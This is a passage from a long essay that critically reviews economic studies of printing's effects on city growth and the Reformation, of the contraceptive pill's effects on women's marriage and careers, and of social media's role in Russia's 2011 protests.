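Only the figures in bold are statistically distinguishable from zero. Almost the whole effect comes from ports, which fits Dittmar's explanation because merchants there had the most use for commercial arithmetic. But the comparison involves just 16 ports with early presses and 29 without. Germany and Italy had 61 of the 135 early print cities with population figures for both 1500 and 1600. In those two countries, the unadjusted growth advantage of print cities over that century was 4% and 2% respectively, partly because printers preferred large cities, which tended to grow slowly. The result therefore depends heavily on adjusting correctly for size.

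### Does distance from Mainz isolate the effect of printing?

Printers might have been good at spotting cities that were about to grow. Dittmar doubted this, since many early printers were wanderers looking for a backer, and ports were less likely than inland cities to get a press. To account for the possibility, he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. The recipe for casting metal type was a trade secret that Gutenberg's former associates and their apprentices carried outwards, so cities near Mainz tended to get presses earlier.

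Dittmar uses distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press, by the same logic as the imaginary telephone line. A city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 4 percentage points less likely to have an early press, and grew about 2% less in the following century. He estimates that an early press added 78 percentage points to a city's growth by 1600, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to more than a tripling in size.

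To check that distance from Mainz affected city growth only through printing, Dittmar tested whether it predicted growth before printing, and reported no significant relationship for 1400–1500. But the estimate for that century is larger than the one for 1500–1600. It is not significant because it is much less precise, so the check cannot rule out that cities near Mainz were already growing faster. In an earlier version that compared cities within the same country, more distant cities grew faster before 1500, but again not significantly, so the evidence on this point is weak.

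He also tried distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and only Mainz gave a significant result. But the estimate for Paris is an implausible −14, compared with 0.58 for Mainz, which suggests that distance from Paris barely predicted who had a press. If so, the Paris test could hardly have detected an effect, and its failure to find one offers little reassurance.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, objected more generally that distance from almost any point will appear to predict almost anything that varies across a map, because neighbouring cities resemble each other in many ways. In 100,000 simulated trials, Zhao made an outcome depend on distance from one random place, then tested whether distance from a different place predicted it. Distance from the wrong place was statistically significant 94% of the time. Zhao also noted that more than 120 cities had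 presses by 1480, and doubted that distance from Mainz could still have been limiting the spread of printing in 1500. Dittmar would presumably reply that 40 of the 100 largest cities still had no press.

Another reason to think that cities with early presses were unusual is that towns quick to build public mechanical clocks were also quick to adopt printing, as Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019) found in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*. Towns with clockmakers and an interest in machines might have prospered even without printing.

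Early presses probably helped some cities grow, especially ports, and the estimate of about 20% is easier to believe than the estimate of 78%. Dittmar's claim that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the century is much weaker. It assumes that cities with presses took no growth from other cities, but some of the migrants they attracted might otherwise have settled elsewhere.

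### Presses and Protestants

Luther called the press "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace". The historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought printing was very important, but they called the thesis that it caused the Reformation "ridiculous". To test this thesis, Rubin (2011), in *Printing and Protestants*, recorded whether each city in western and central Europe had a press by 1500, and whether the city was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600.

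In the raw data, cities with presses were less likely to become Protestant. Italy had more early print cities than any other country and stayed Catholic. Bishops and their clergy were among the printers' best customers, and cities with a bishop were slower to leave the Church. Rubin adjusted for this and many other factors, including a city's distance from Luther's Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement. He then used distance from Mainz as an instrument, as Dittmar had.

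| City Protestant by | Effect of an early press, after adjustments | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | not distinguishable from zero | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The version Rubin published in 2014 gives the last figure as at least 29 points. Rubin attributed the decline over the century to politics, the further spread of printing and the Catholic Church's recovery of lost ground.

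The gap between the columns is worrying. For 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most, the ordinary comparison shows no clear effect, while the instrumental estimate is enormous. Rubin argues that literate, clerical cities attracted presses and resisted reform, which would hide the true effect in the ordinary comparison. He may well be right, but then the case for a large early effect rests entirely on the instrument, distance from Mainz. Rubin also found that this distance did not predict sixteenth-century city growth in his sample, and Dittmar's result requires that it does. The samples differ because Rubin left out regions where every city had the same religion, but the relationship is clearly not robust.

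Rubin's estimates mainly cover the Holy Roman Empire, a collection of princely states and self-governing cities centred on Germany. They exclude Italy and Spain, where rulers and the Church kept every city Catholic, whether or not it had a press. This exclusion was unavoidable, because a comparison between cities needs some that converted and some that did not, but it limits the conclusion. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, likewise accept that print was crucial in Germany but question whether the German pattern holds elsewhere.

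Luther's ideas may have been available almost everywhere in Germany. Zhao examined 904 pamphlet editions of Luther's writings from 1517 to 1530 and found that nearly half were printed more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg. When a pamphlet appeared both inside and outside that radius, the average delay was about a month. Cantoni's *Adopting a New Religion* (2010) instead explained the spread of Protestantism by the calculations of local rulers. Defying the Catholic emperor was dangerous, and a lord was safer if a powerful neighbour had done it first. The 2011 version concludes that these calculations mattered more than any shortage of preachers or of knowledge about the new creed.

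This helps to explain which places turned Protestant, but print could still have been indispensable to the movement, even if it explains little about why one city joined and the next did not. If pamphlets reached the whole Empire within weeks, comparisons between cities would miss part of their effect, as with the imaginary telephones.

The Reformation also changed printing. According to Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, it played a decisive part in moving German printing from Latin into the vernacular. Pettegree's *Print and the Reformation* describes how the Reformation revolutionised the book market and the look of books, beginning with the partnership in Wittenberg between Luther and the artist Lucas Cranach. Rubin avoided most of the problem of reverse causation by counting only presses that existed before 1500, seventeen years before Luther's protest.

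### Competition among printers

Whether a city had a press is a crude measure, since a press can print anything. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) looked at what printers produced. They assembled records of nearly 300,000 publications from 1454 to 1600 and classified religious works in German-speaking cities as Protestant or Catholic by the wording of their titles. The method was right 86% of the time when they tested it on 459 authors whose religion they knew.

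They found that the number of competing printers mattered. About 40% of print cities had a single firm, and firms in the others often colluded. A printer with a monopoly usually did the city council's official printing, so he had good reason not to offend it. A rival without such a contract had less to lose by printing Luther, whose works sold well. Some printers published Luther and the pope's condemnation of him in the same year. In an earlier paper, *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, the same economists reported that cities with more competing firms in 1517 went on to produce more Protestant works.

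Competition might reflect a lively city that was ready for reform, so the study used printers' deaths to isolate the effect of competition. When a master printer died, agreements between firms tended to collapse and newcomers moved in, and the date of a death has little to do with a city's religious mood. Cities that lost a printer shortly before 1517 had more competition when Luther's writings arrived. They printed more Protestant material and were more likely to pass Reformation laws, which reorganised worship, schools and poor relief.

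The same method improved the evidence on growth. Business manuals predicted city growth, while other kinds of book did not. Deaths among the printers of those manuals led to more manuals and faster growth, while the deaths of other printers had minimal effect. This is better evidence than distance from Mainz, because a death is a sudden, local event, while distance varies with many other geographic differences. An epidemic could still bias the test by killing printers and disrupting a city's religion or trade at the same time. For growth, the weak effect of other printers' deaths makes that less likely, since an epidemic would not have killed only the printers of business manuals.

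The press, and particularly competition between presses, made German cities more likely to adopt the Reformation in its first decades. Printing was not sufficient, since Italy stayed Catholic, and so did Cologne, a leading centre of German printing. It is harder to say whether printing was necessary. The followers of Jan Hus had kept a breakaway church going in Bohemia before Gutenberg printed anything, so a religious revolt could survive on preaching and manuscripts. But theirs stayed largely in one kingdom, and it seems unlikely that Luther's would have spread so far, so fast, without print.

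### Printing in China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire

Chinese printers were producing books by the ninth century, usually by carving a whole page into a block of wood, according to Quillette's *From Incunables to iPhones* (2023). Printers in China and Korea later used movable type made of wood, ceramic and metal, also before Gutenberg, but neither country had anything like the Reformation. In China, officials and commercial publishers printed the classics that candidates studied for the civil service examinations, which tied the educated more closely to the existing order. The Korean court controlled much of the casting and use of metal type.

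These cases are evidence against any claim that printing by itself overturns religious authority. They are weaker evidence against Eisenstein, who was writing about an alphabetic script in a continent of rival states. A Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters, so movable type offered a smaller saving over carved blocks. A German printer in trouble with one ruler could also move to a nearby town under another ruler, which was harder in a unified empire.

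The Ottoman Empire looks like the opposite case. Ottoman Muslims knew about printing but did not run a press for Turkish books until Ibrahim Müteferrika got the sultan's permission in 1727, and he published only 17 titles. Many histories report that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced this story through generations of retelling, much of it by Europeans, and found no surviving decree. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century and Armenian printers by the 1560s, so there was no ban on all printing.

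If there was a ban, rulers kept the technology out. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin argued in 2012 that sultans had reason to restrict printing because it would weaken the religious scholars they relied on for legitimacy. If there was no ban, readers were probably content with the manuscripts that a large, skilled body of scribes supplied. The short list of books Müteferrika printed suggests that permission alone did not create a mass market. In either case, adoption depended on the society, and historians can't use the Ottoman Empire to show what Europe would have been like without presses, because the two differed in too many other ways.

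### The weaker case for science

Economists can study the Reformation by comparing cities with and without presses, but they have no comparison as good for science. By the time Copernicus published his theory in 1543, printing had been common across western Europe for two generations, and astronomers wrote to each other and bought books across borders, so there was no similar group of astronomers without access to printed books. Printing was not sufficient to transform astronomy, since China had printed books for centuries without a comparable change.

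Eisenstein's argument about Brahe and his tables is plausible, and no rival account easily explains how a teenager could have made that comparison from manuscripts. But we cannot tell from a few well-chosen careers how much more slowly astronomy would have advanced without print. Dittmar also notes that industrial techniques spread mostly through the movement of skilled workers rather than through books, and that the earliest known published instructions for casting type date from 1540, some ninety years after Gutenberg began. Printing very likely sped up the exchange and checking of results, but the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

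Brahe's own career offers evidence both for and against the importance of print. He started from printed tables, but his later, far better observations stayed largely in manuscript during his lifetime. Johannes Kepler, who used them to work out that the planets move in ellipses, had to go to Prague and work for Brahe to see them.

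## Did the contraceptive pill change women's careers and marriages?

Economists can compare women who had access to the pill with similar women who did not, a kind of comparison they lack for early modern science. For a few years around 1970, American states differed in whether an unmarried woman of 18 could get a prescription without her parents' consent. Economists have used those differences to test whether the pill delayed marriage and brought women into the professions. Early studies attributed much of both changes to the pill. Later work corrected the dates of the laws and attributed most of the delay in marriage to legal abortion.

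### Why the timing proves little

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960, and young women's careers and marriages changed quickly about a decade later. *The Power of the Pill* (Goldin and Katz, 2002) reports that women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Almost half of the women graduates born in 1950 married before they were 23, compared with fewer than 30% of those born in 1957.

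The ten-year gap arose mostly because single women adopted the pill later than married women. Married women took up the pill at once, and by 1965, 41% of those under 30 who used contraception were on it. But no state then let a doctor prescribe it to an unmarried minor without a parent's consent, and in most states a woman was a minor until 21. In 1966 only 12 of the colleges that answered a survey would prescribe it to unmarried students. Use among single students rose sharply starting with women born around 1948, and within a few years marriage ages and professional school enrolments began to climb.

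That fits the pill as an explanation, but it fits others too. The women's movement revived in the same years. Complaints of sex discrimination to the federal enforcement agency rose from about 3,150 in 1970 to 18,150 in 1973, and in 1972 Congress guaranteed women equal access to federally funded colleges. The Vietnam War changed which young men had reason to stay in education. Five states made abortion legally available in 1970, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 1973.

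Goldin and Katz argue that some of these changes came too late. The guidelines for the 1972 law on colleges, for example, appeared only in 1975. They also point out that nearly all the growth in women medical students came from more women applying, not from schools accepting a larger share of them. This second argument is only moderately persuasive, since women may apply because they expect fairer treatment. Goldin and Katz call feminism the hardest to assess of the rival explanations that concern women's own choices. A woman who started law school in 1972 had the pill, a women's movement and the prospect of a fairer employer, and national trends cannot show which of them mattered.

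### An accident of law

In 1969 an 18-year-old woman could legally get the pill without a parent's consent in nine states. By 1971 she could in 30, and by 1974 in almost all of them. The laws changed mostly for reasons unrelated to contraception. The government could draft men for Vietnam at 18, but they could not vote until 21, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age. Many states lowered the general age of majority around the same time, which incidentally let 18-year-olds consent to medical treatment. In other states, courts or legislatures accepted that a "mature minor" could consent.

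This is a natural experiment, and economists analysed it with difference-in-differences, comparing changes between generations in states with the new laws and states without them. This method works only if the timing of the laws had nothing to do with women's ambitions. Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, checked whether the characteristics of states in 1960 predicted how soon they changed their laws. Only the share of Catholics did, with more Catholic states changing their laws later. Women's schooling, wages, age at marriage and ownership of washing machines did not. With 51 observations (the states and the District of Columbia), such a test could easily miss a real relationship. But Bailey also found that, among states that acted by lowering the age of majority, those with more Vietnam casualties tended to act sooner, as the legal history would suggest.

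The laws affected who took the pill. In a national survey from 1971, Goldin and Katz found that use among never-married women aged 17 to 19 was 36–40% higher in the states with permissive laws. Some women in other states got the pill anyway by telling a doctor that they were engaged or had irregular periods, so the laws had smaller effects than the pill itself.

### How the pill could affect women who never took it

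Goldin and Katz describe a direct effect on women who use the pill and an indirect effect through the marriage market. In their model of the direct effect, a woman chooses between marrying early without a career and marrying later with one. A career is worth *a* to each partner, and waiting imposes a loss of λ on each, which covers abstinence and the delay in setting up a home. She waits if *a* is greater than λ. The pill reduces λ because a couple no longer have to choose between abstaining and risking a pregnancy.

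Suppose λ falls from 6 to 3. A woman whose career is worth 8 would have waited anyway, and is now better off by 3. A woman whose career is worth 4 would have married early but now waits, and gains 1. A woman whose career is worth 2 still marries early, but she is worse off because men rank partners by what they bring to a marriage, and other women have moved ahead of her.

The pill can also indirectly affect women who don't take it. When most people marry at 22, many of the men a woman might have married are already married by the time she is 28. If others wait too, she has more choice at 28, and both she and her eventual husband know better what they want. Each postponement makes the next one easier, and late marriage can replace early marriage as the social equilibrium. As with the imaginary office workers, the change in behaviour could be much larger than the initial change in how hard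 it was to wait.

In 1996 the economists George Akerlof, Janet Yellen and Michael Katz (not the Katz who worked with Goldin) modelled a less beneficial change of equilibrium. Under the old custom, a man who got his girlfriend pregnant generally married her, and a woman could refuse sex unless he promised to do so. In their model, women who could rely on contraception or abortion needed that promise less. Women who still wanted it had to compete with those who did not ask for it, and the custom weakened for everyone. Women who would not or could not use the pill or have an abortion ended up worse off.

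Both models predict fewer early marriages, but for different reasons. In Goldin and Katz's model, couples choose to wait. In the model by Akerlof and colleagues, men stop marrying women they have made pregnant, so more children are born outside marriage.

### The first estimates

Goldin and Katz used the 1980 census to study about 60,000 women graduates born between 1935 and 1957, 41% of whom had married before 23. A woman was about 2 percentage points less likely to marry before 23 where minors could consent to the pill by the time she was 18, and about 3 points less likely where they could by the time she was 17. The share marrying before 23 fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so these estimates would explain 24% to 37% of the decline.

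Goldin and Katz's own results show how hard it was to separate the pill's effect from abortion's. When they added the abortion rate in each woman's home state, the estimate for the pill fell to 1 point and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When they also let each state follow its own steady trend, the pill's effect came back and abortion's vanished. They took this as evidence for the pill's effect, but the estimate is fragile because it depends so much on how one models state trends.

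Their evidence on careers is weaker still. The share of women graduates working as lawyers, doctors, dentists or vets rose by 1.7 points between 1970 and 1990, and they attribute most of this increase, 1.2 to 1.6 points, to the pill. But here they compared generations across the whole country rather than states with different laws, using 60 averages by age and census year. They allowed for a steady trend, but anything else that affected the same generations at the same time, such as feminism, could produce the same pattern.

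Bailey compared both births and women's work across states, and included women without degrees. She found that access to the pill before 21 raised women's workforce participation at ages 26 to 30 by about 8%, and that women with early access worked at least 68 more hours a year at those ages. She attributed these increases to later motherhood. She had estimated that early access cut the chance of a first birth before 22 by 7 to 9 percentage points.

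The estimate for births was wrong. Bailey lost her original code when a hard disk failed, and could not reproduce the result when other researchers asked for it. In *Erratum and Addendum*, Bailey (2009) traced the problem to coding errors. For the 1995 survey, her program had kept only women who had married more than once, and had given them a hundred times their proper weight. The corrected fall in births before age 22 was between 0.9 and 1.5 points. Her estimates for work came from a different survey and did not contain these errors, but she acknowledged that the smaller effect on births cast doubt on her explanation for the effects on work.

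### When two laws arrive together

Suppose that abortion is legal for adults in 30 states of equal size. Ten pass a law that lets unmarried 18-year-olds consent to any medical treatment, including the pill and abortion. Ten let them consent to the pill only, and the other ten let them consent to neither. Suppose also that the pill has no effect on marriage, while access to abortion cuts the share of women who marry before 21 by 5 percentage points.

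| What an 18-year-old can consent to | Married before 21, older generation | Married before 21, younger generation | Change | Change compared with "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44% | 40% | −4 | – |
| The pill and abortion | 46% | 37% | −9 | −5 |
| The pill only | 45% | 41% | −4 | 0 |

A researcher who records only the pill laws will combine the last two groups. Marriage before 21 fell by an average of 6.5 points in those 20 states and by 4 in the others, so a researcher using difference-in-differences would conclude that the pill reduced it by 2.5 points, although the pill had no effect. Checking that the states moved in parallel beforehand would not reveal the mistake, because both laws took effect at the same time. Controlling for whether abortion was legal would not help either, because it was legal in all 30 states.

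The researcher can solve the problem by recording who could consent to abortion, because the pill-only states then show the effect of the pill alone. This works only if the dates of the laws are right. If the researcher wrongly lists the pill-only states as having no law, every state listed as giving access to the pill also gives access to abortion. The researcher then attributes the full 5 points to the pill, and no statistical method can divide them between the pill and abortion.

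### Myers's new dates

Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, argued that earlier studies had both problems. In her 2012 draft, *Power of the pill or power of abortion?*, she noted that for 35 of 51 jurisdictions, four earlier studies disagreed about when unmarried teenagers could first consent to the pill. Goldin and Katz date access in California from 1968, among the earliest states, while Bailey dates it from 1972. In Ohio, a court had accepted the idea of a mature minor in 1956, so Bailey dates access from 1965, when a Supreme Court ruling weakened the state's restrictions on contraception. Goldin and Katz thought it unclear whether the doctrine covered birth control, and list the minimum age for consent to the pill as still 21 in 1971.

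Myers used statutes, court rulings, attorneys general's opinions and newspaper reports to date the laws. Her dates differ from Goldin and Katz's in 27 states and from Bailey's in 20, and she attributes most of the discrepancies to errors, not to ambiguous laws. She also distinguished between states where abortion was illegal, states where it was legal but minors needed a parent's consent, and states where minors could consent themselves. Earlier work on marriage had controlled only for whether abortion was legal or how common it was.

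She then reran the earlier studies. Changing only the dates in Goldin and Katz's analysis to her own reduced the pill's estimated effect on marriage before 23 from 2 percentage points to 0.01. The result for births was closer to the invented example. In a broader sample than Bailey had used, the pill still appeared to reduce early births under the new dates, until Myers added the detailed controls for access to abortion.

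For women in general, not just graduates, Myers found that access to the pill had little or no effect on marriage or motherhood at young ages. Abortion had large effects:

| Before age 19 | Abortion legal, but minors need a parent's consent | Abortion legal and minors can consent |
|---|---|---|
| First birth | −2.8 points | −5.0 points |
| First marriage | −4.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Marriage followed by a birth within eight months | −3.2 points | −5.6 points |

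Without legal abortion or the pill, about 16% of the women would have given birth before 19, so a reduction of 5 percentage points is nearly a third. Brookings' *What can economic research tell us about the effect of abortion access* reports that the published article estimates legalisation reduced the number of teenage mothers by 34% and the number of teenage brides by 20%.

The last row of the table suggests that abortion delayed marriage mainly by preventing weddings that a pregnancy would have forced, since "shotgun" marriages fell by about as much as all marriages. Births fell as well, so many women probably ended pregnancies that would once have led to a wedding. This process is simpler than the one Akerlof and colleagues described, in which a custom collapsed.

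### How a better contraceptive could leave births unchanged

Myers argues that the pill, although very effective, did not reduce teenage births because more teenagers had sex. Thirty-five percent of women born in 1950 had sex before 18, compared with 47% of those born in 1955. Some new pill users also gave up condoms, so the share of young unmarried women who used any contraception the first time they had sex rose only from 31% among those born in 1945 to 34% among those born in 1955.

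In a rough calculation for these two generations, Myers assumed that more of the younger women went on the pill later, and estimated that the chance of pregnancy in the first year of sexual activity fell from 63% to 49%. But the share who had sex before 18 rose from 31% to 47%. Multiplying the two gives a pregnancy rate among all women of 20% (0.31 × 0.63) in the older generation and 23% (0.47 × 0.49) in the younger one. Pregnancy can therefore become more common even as sex becomes less likely to lead to it, because more women start having sex young.

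This also weakens Goldin and Katz's argument that the pill must have mattered more than abortion because far more women used it. In 1971, 17% of college women aged 18 and 19 had taken the pill and 2% had had an abortion. But many women on the pill would otherwise have used a condom or abstained, while most women who had an abortion would otherwise have had a baby. A technology that fewer people use can have the larger effect if it changes the outcome nearly every time.

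The pill did delay births where abortion was hard to get. Many women travelled to other states for abortions before 1973, accounting for 42% of legal abortions in 1971. Myers therefore looked separately at states that had legalised abortion early and states more than 500 miles from the main places where it was legal. In these states, being able to consent to the pill cut births before age 19 by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for abortion. The effect of each technology depended on whether women had access to the other. The Institute for Women's Policy Research, an American think tank, makes the same point in *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*.

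### The case for the pill

Bailey had answered the argument about abortion in her 2009 correction, before Myers's draft appeared. She looked at women born before 1950 and found that, at ages 18 to 22, early access to the pill lowered the share who had given birth by 2 to 2.8 percentage points. These women were at least 21 when the first states repealed their abortion bans in 1970, so legal abortion could hardly explain the reduction. In her full sample the reduction was about 1 point, and it appeared only at ages 18 to 21, when the consent laws should have mattered, with no effect at 15 to 17 or 23 to 26.

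This is a good test, but it relies on 12 states that changed their laws before 1970, including Idaho, Nevada, Oklahoma and Utah. Women there came of age at 18 and men at 21, and Bailey had assumed that women could therefore consent to medical care at 18. In 2011 she and Melanie Guldi revised their dates, and according to Myers they now held that the lower age had not applied to medical care. Myers found no evidence for this revision and thinks the lower age probably did apply. Bailey's best evidence against the abortion explanation therefore depends partly on a reading of the law that she later gave up but that Myers, her critic, accepts. Georgia, Maryland and Arkansas, also among the 12, had begun to permit some abortions by 1969, although they were rare in Arkansas and Georgia.

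Estimates of abortion's effect rely heavily on the few places that legalised it before most of the country did in 1973. These included New York and California, which were unusual in many ways. But Myers's estimates grew when she dropped the states that had partly relaxed their abortion laws, and again when she limited the sample to places where travel for an abortion was unnecessary or difficult. Both changes improved the comparison, which should make the estimates larger if abortion was the real cause. On present evidence, abortion did more than the pill to delay marriage and motherhood among teenagers.

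### College degrees and newer methods

None of this settles whether the pill helped women get degrees or enter the professions. *Power of the Pill?* (Deneault, 2024) re-examined the effect on education using Myers's dates and surveys from 2009 to 2019, when the women were at least 50. With the older form of difference-in-differences, it estimated that access to the pill at 18 raised the share of women with a degree by half a percentage point, from an average of 26%. Earlier studies had found effects of about the same size.

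The older method can mislead when states change their laws at different times, because it partly compares states that change later with states that have already changed. Suppose the pill raises graduation by 1 point in the first generation with access and by 3 points in the third. A state that gets access two generations after its neighbour will then gain 1 point while the neighbour gains about 2 more, and subtracting the neighbour's gain makes the pill appear to reduce graduation. Newer estimators avoid this by comparing each state only with states that have not yet changed their laws. When Deneault used two of them, the effect on degrees was no longer detectable. She also found no consistent effect on whether women chose male-dominated subjects, such as engineering and finance.

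Deneault's evidence shows that the earlier finding was not robust, but she does not claim to have shown that the effect is zero. The newer estimators need a lot of data and can be imprecise, so they could miss an effect as small as half a point. She also found that, before abortion became available, women's education was already following a different trend in the states that legalised it early. This is a reason to distrust estimates of abortion's effect on education and to be cautious about estimates for other outcomes, though it does not show that Myers's results on marriage have the same problem.

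Deneault raises a more basic doubt about the approach. Economists who have researched the laws disagree about when a woman in Ohio could get the pill, so she and her doctor may not have known either. A woman who was legally barred from getting the pill at 18 could also get it at 21, or sooner if she married. The studies therefore estimate the effect of some women getting the pill up to three years earlier than others, which is a much smaller change than its invention.

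Women may also have changed their plans before they could get the pill. The Institute for Women's Policy Research points out that knowing she will be able to control when she has children can shape a young woman's ambitions. A 17-year-old in a strict state in 1970 knew that she could have the pill at 21, in time for law school. If that encouraged her to apply, the pill changed her career. But a comparison between states would miss this effect, because girls in permissive states had the same prospect. It would also miss a nationwide change in marriage customs like those that Goldin and Katz or Akerlof and colleagues described. Goldin and Katz accept that their method probably misses part of the pill's effect for this reason.

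In the early 1960s, some states still restricted the sale of contraceptives even to married women, so that period allows a comparison closer to having no pill at all. In a 2010 study of married women, Bailey linked the pill's introduction to a large fall in births, and Myers does not dispute that result.

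## Did social media cause revolutions?

Economists could study the pill by comparing thousands of marriages across dozens of states. Revolutions are rare, and each usually depends on events in one capital city, so there is much less to compare. There is still fairly good evidence that online networks increase protest. The evidence that they bring down governments is much weaker, and they seem to have had little influence over what replaced the governments that fell.

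### The dispute of 2009 to 2011

Journalists began writing about "Twitter revolutions" in 2009, when crowds in Moldova and then Iran protested against election results. The US State Department took the idea seriously enough to ask Twitter to postpone maintenance during the Iranian protests. The Journalist's Resource, a Harvard website that summarises research, points out that Iran's government survived. But in early 2011 protesters forced out the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt within a month of each other. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive who helped run the Facebook page that called for Egypt's first day of protest, said, "If you want to have a free society, just give them the Internet."

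Three writers had already set out the main positions. Clay Shirky argued in *Here Comes Everybody* (2008) that online tools let large groups coordinate easily, without the parties and unions that used to organize them. Malcolm Gladwell replied in the *New Yorker* in 2010 that dangerous protest depends on close friendships, like those among the four students who began the 1960 sit-in at a segregated lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. He argued that online networks mostly connect acquaintances, who will pass on a message but won't face the police together. Evgeny Morozov warned in *The Net Delusion* (2011) that dictators would use the same networks to spread propaganda and to watch dissidents, who had listed their friends there.

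When Shirky and Gladwell debated the matter in 2011, Gladwell said that Shirky had to show that the uprisings would have been impossible without social media. Shirky made the weaker claim that social media gave protesters new strategies and that these had sometimes been decisive. Both men could be right if social media made an uprising much more likely without being necessary for it.

People who claimed that social media caused revolutions tended to treat three questions as one: whether social media increased protest, whether it brought down governments, and whether it created new political orders. These questions need separate answers. In Iran in 2009, for example, huge crowds protested but did not bring down the government.

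### A natural experiment in Russia

Places with more social media users may have more protests because the people who join networks early are also more likely to protest, so the correlation alone doesn't show that social media causes protests. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, addressed this problem by using an accident in the history of VKontakte (VK), a Russian network much like Facebook.

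Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. At first he invited only students from the university's online forum, and he approved each account himself. Those students came from all over Russia, and their friends and relatives at home were among the next to join. A social network is more useful when more of a user's friends are on it, so cities that started early were still ahead in VK adoption in 2011.

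Enikolopov and colleagues therefore used the number of Durov's fellow students from each city as an instrumental variable for VK use. They counted students born within two years of him and adjusted for the number who were three to seven years older or younger. They made this adjustment because a city that always sent many students to Saint Petersburg might be unusual in ways that affect protest, but there is no obvious reason why a city that happened to send more in Durov's years than before or after should be more rebellious. All but one city sent fewer than 40 students, so differences between cohorts could easily arise by chance. The university's admission records were not available, so the economists took the students' home cities from profiles on Odnoklassniki, a rival network.

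The protests began after the parliamentary election of 4 December 2011, when videos of ballot-stuffing in favour of the ruling party, United Russia, spread online. The study covers 625 cities, excluding Moscow and Saint Petersburg. According to the article's text, 133 of these cities had a protest on the first weekend, but the averages in its tables imply about 84, or 13%. In the original estimates, 10% more VK users raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. In an average city, 1,000 more users meant about 50 more protesters.

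An increase from 13% to nearly 18% for 10% more users is a very large effect. Without the instrument, the estimate is about 0.6 points, so using the instrument makes it nearly eight times as large. Rubin's results on printing and Protestantism had a similar gap. Enikolopov and colleagues suggest that the people who joined VK were otherwise less likely to protest, or that VK mattered most in the cities where Durov's contemporaries made the most difference to its spread. Either is possible, but the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

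The checks on the direction of causation are good. VK use in 2011 did not predict where people had protested before VK existed, whether in the last years of the Soviet Union, in the labour disputes of 1997–2002 or in 2005. The economists also repeated the first step of their analysis, which linked students to VK use, with 62 other universities. Students of Durov's age at his own university predicted VK use better than those at all but four of the others, two of which were also in Saint Petersburg.

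### Coordination or information?

VK might have increased protest by turning people against the government or by helping existing opponents organise. Enikolopov and colleagues favour the second explanation. Where VK had more users, the government won more votes in the elections of 2008, 2011 and 2012. In a large poll taken weeks before the 2011 election, people in cities with more VK users were more likely to approve of Vladimir Putin and less likely to say they might protest. Most political posts on VK before the election were neutral, and many were jokes.

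The differences between cities also fit the idea that VK helped people coordinate. VK had a larger effect on protest in bigger cities, where organising a crowd is harder, but its effect on votes did not grow with city size. People can only organise with others on the same network. In cities of more than 100,000 people, protests were smaller where users were more evenly split between VK and Facebook, even though news of the fraud was available on both. This last result is a correlation, since the economists had no instrument for the split.

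They acknowledge in a footnote that the poll came before the election, while the news that mattered most came after it. Someone who approved of Putin in November could have watched a video of ballot-stuffing on VK on 5 December and joined a protest on the 10th. VK would then have contributed to the protests partly by spreading information, even though its earlier content had favoured the government. They answer that VK still appeared to increase the government's vote in 2016, long after the fraud was known, but this answer became weaker when they corrected an error in the data.

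### What the correction changed

In *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023), Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities. The errors affected two of the factors they had adjusted for, each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. With the correct coordinates, a standard measure of the instrument's strength, which should be above about 10, fell from 11 to 0.7, and the estimates for protest became too imprecise to use.

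The economists attribute this to a technical problem. The corrected distances are almost perfectly correlated, which can distort the calculation. They prefer to use driving distances, arguing that students probably travelled by road. This restores the instrument and most of the results.

| Effect of 10% more VK users | Original estimate | Corrected estimate | 95% range, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
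| Chance of a protest | +4.6 points | +4.3 points | 1.6 to 11.6 |
| Number of protesters | +19% | +18% | 1% to 51% |
| Vote for United Russia, 2011 | +2.6 points | +1.9 points | 0.02 to 6.4 |
| Vote for Putin, 2012 | +1.5 points | +1.0 points | 0.02 to 3.4 |
| Vote for United Russia, 2016 | +2.1 points | +1.5 points | −0.2 to 4.6 |

The effect on protest still holds, but most of the effects on votes are now barely distinguishable from zero. The effect on votes in 2016 and VK's negative effect on people's willingness to protest before the election are now indistinguishable from zero. These results were the main evidence that VK did not work by turning people against the government, so the case for coordination now depends more on the comparison between large and small cities.

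It is also doubtful that the problem was purely technical. Enikolopov and colleagues tried to show that it was by adding random noise to one of the distances, and the instrument recovered. But noise also makes an adjustment less effective, so the instrument would probably have recovered even if the distances were a rival explanation. The two corrected distances together also predict VK use strongly and precisely, with more users in cities that were close to Saint Petersburg relative to Moscow. Such cities might have had more of Durov's fellow students and more VK users simply because of their location. However, the results are similar when the economists adjust for only one of the two distances, and it is hard to see why geography would favour students of Durov's age over those a few years older or younger. VK probably increased protest in 2011, but the estimated size of the effect depends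 on a choice the economists made after their first approach failed.

### Evidence from other countries

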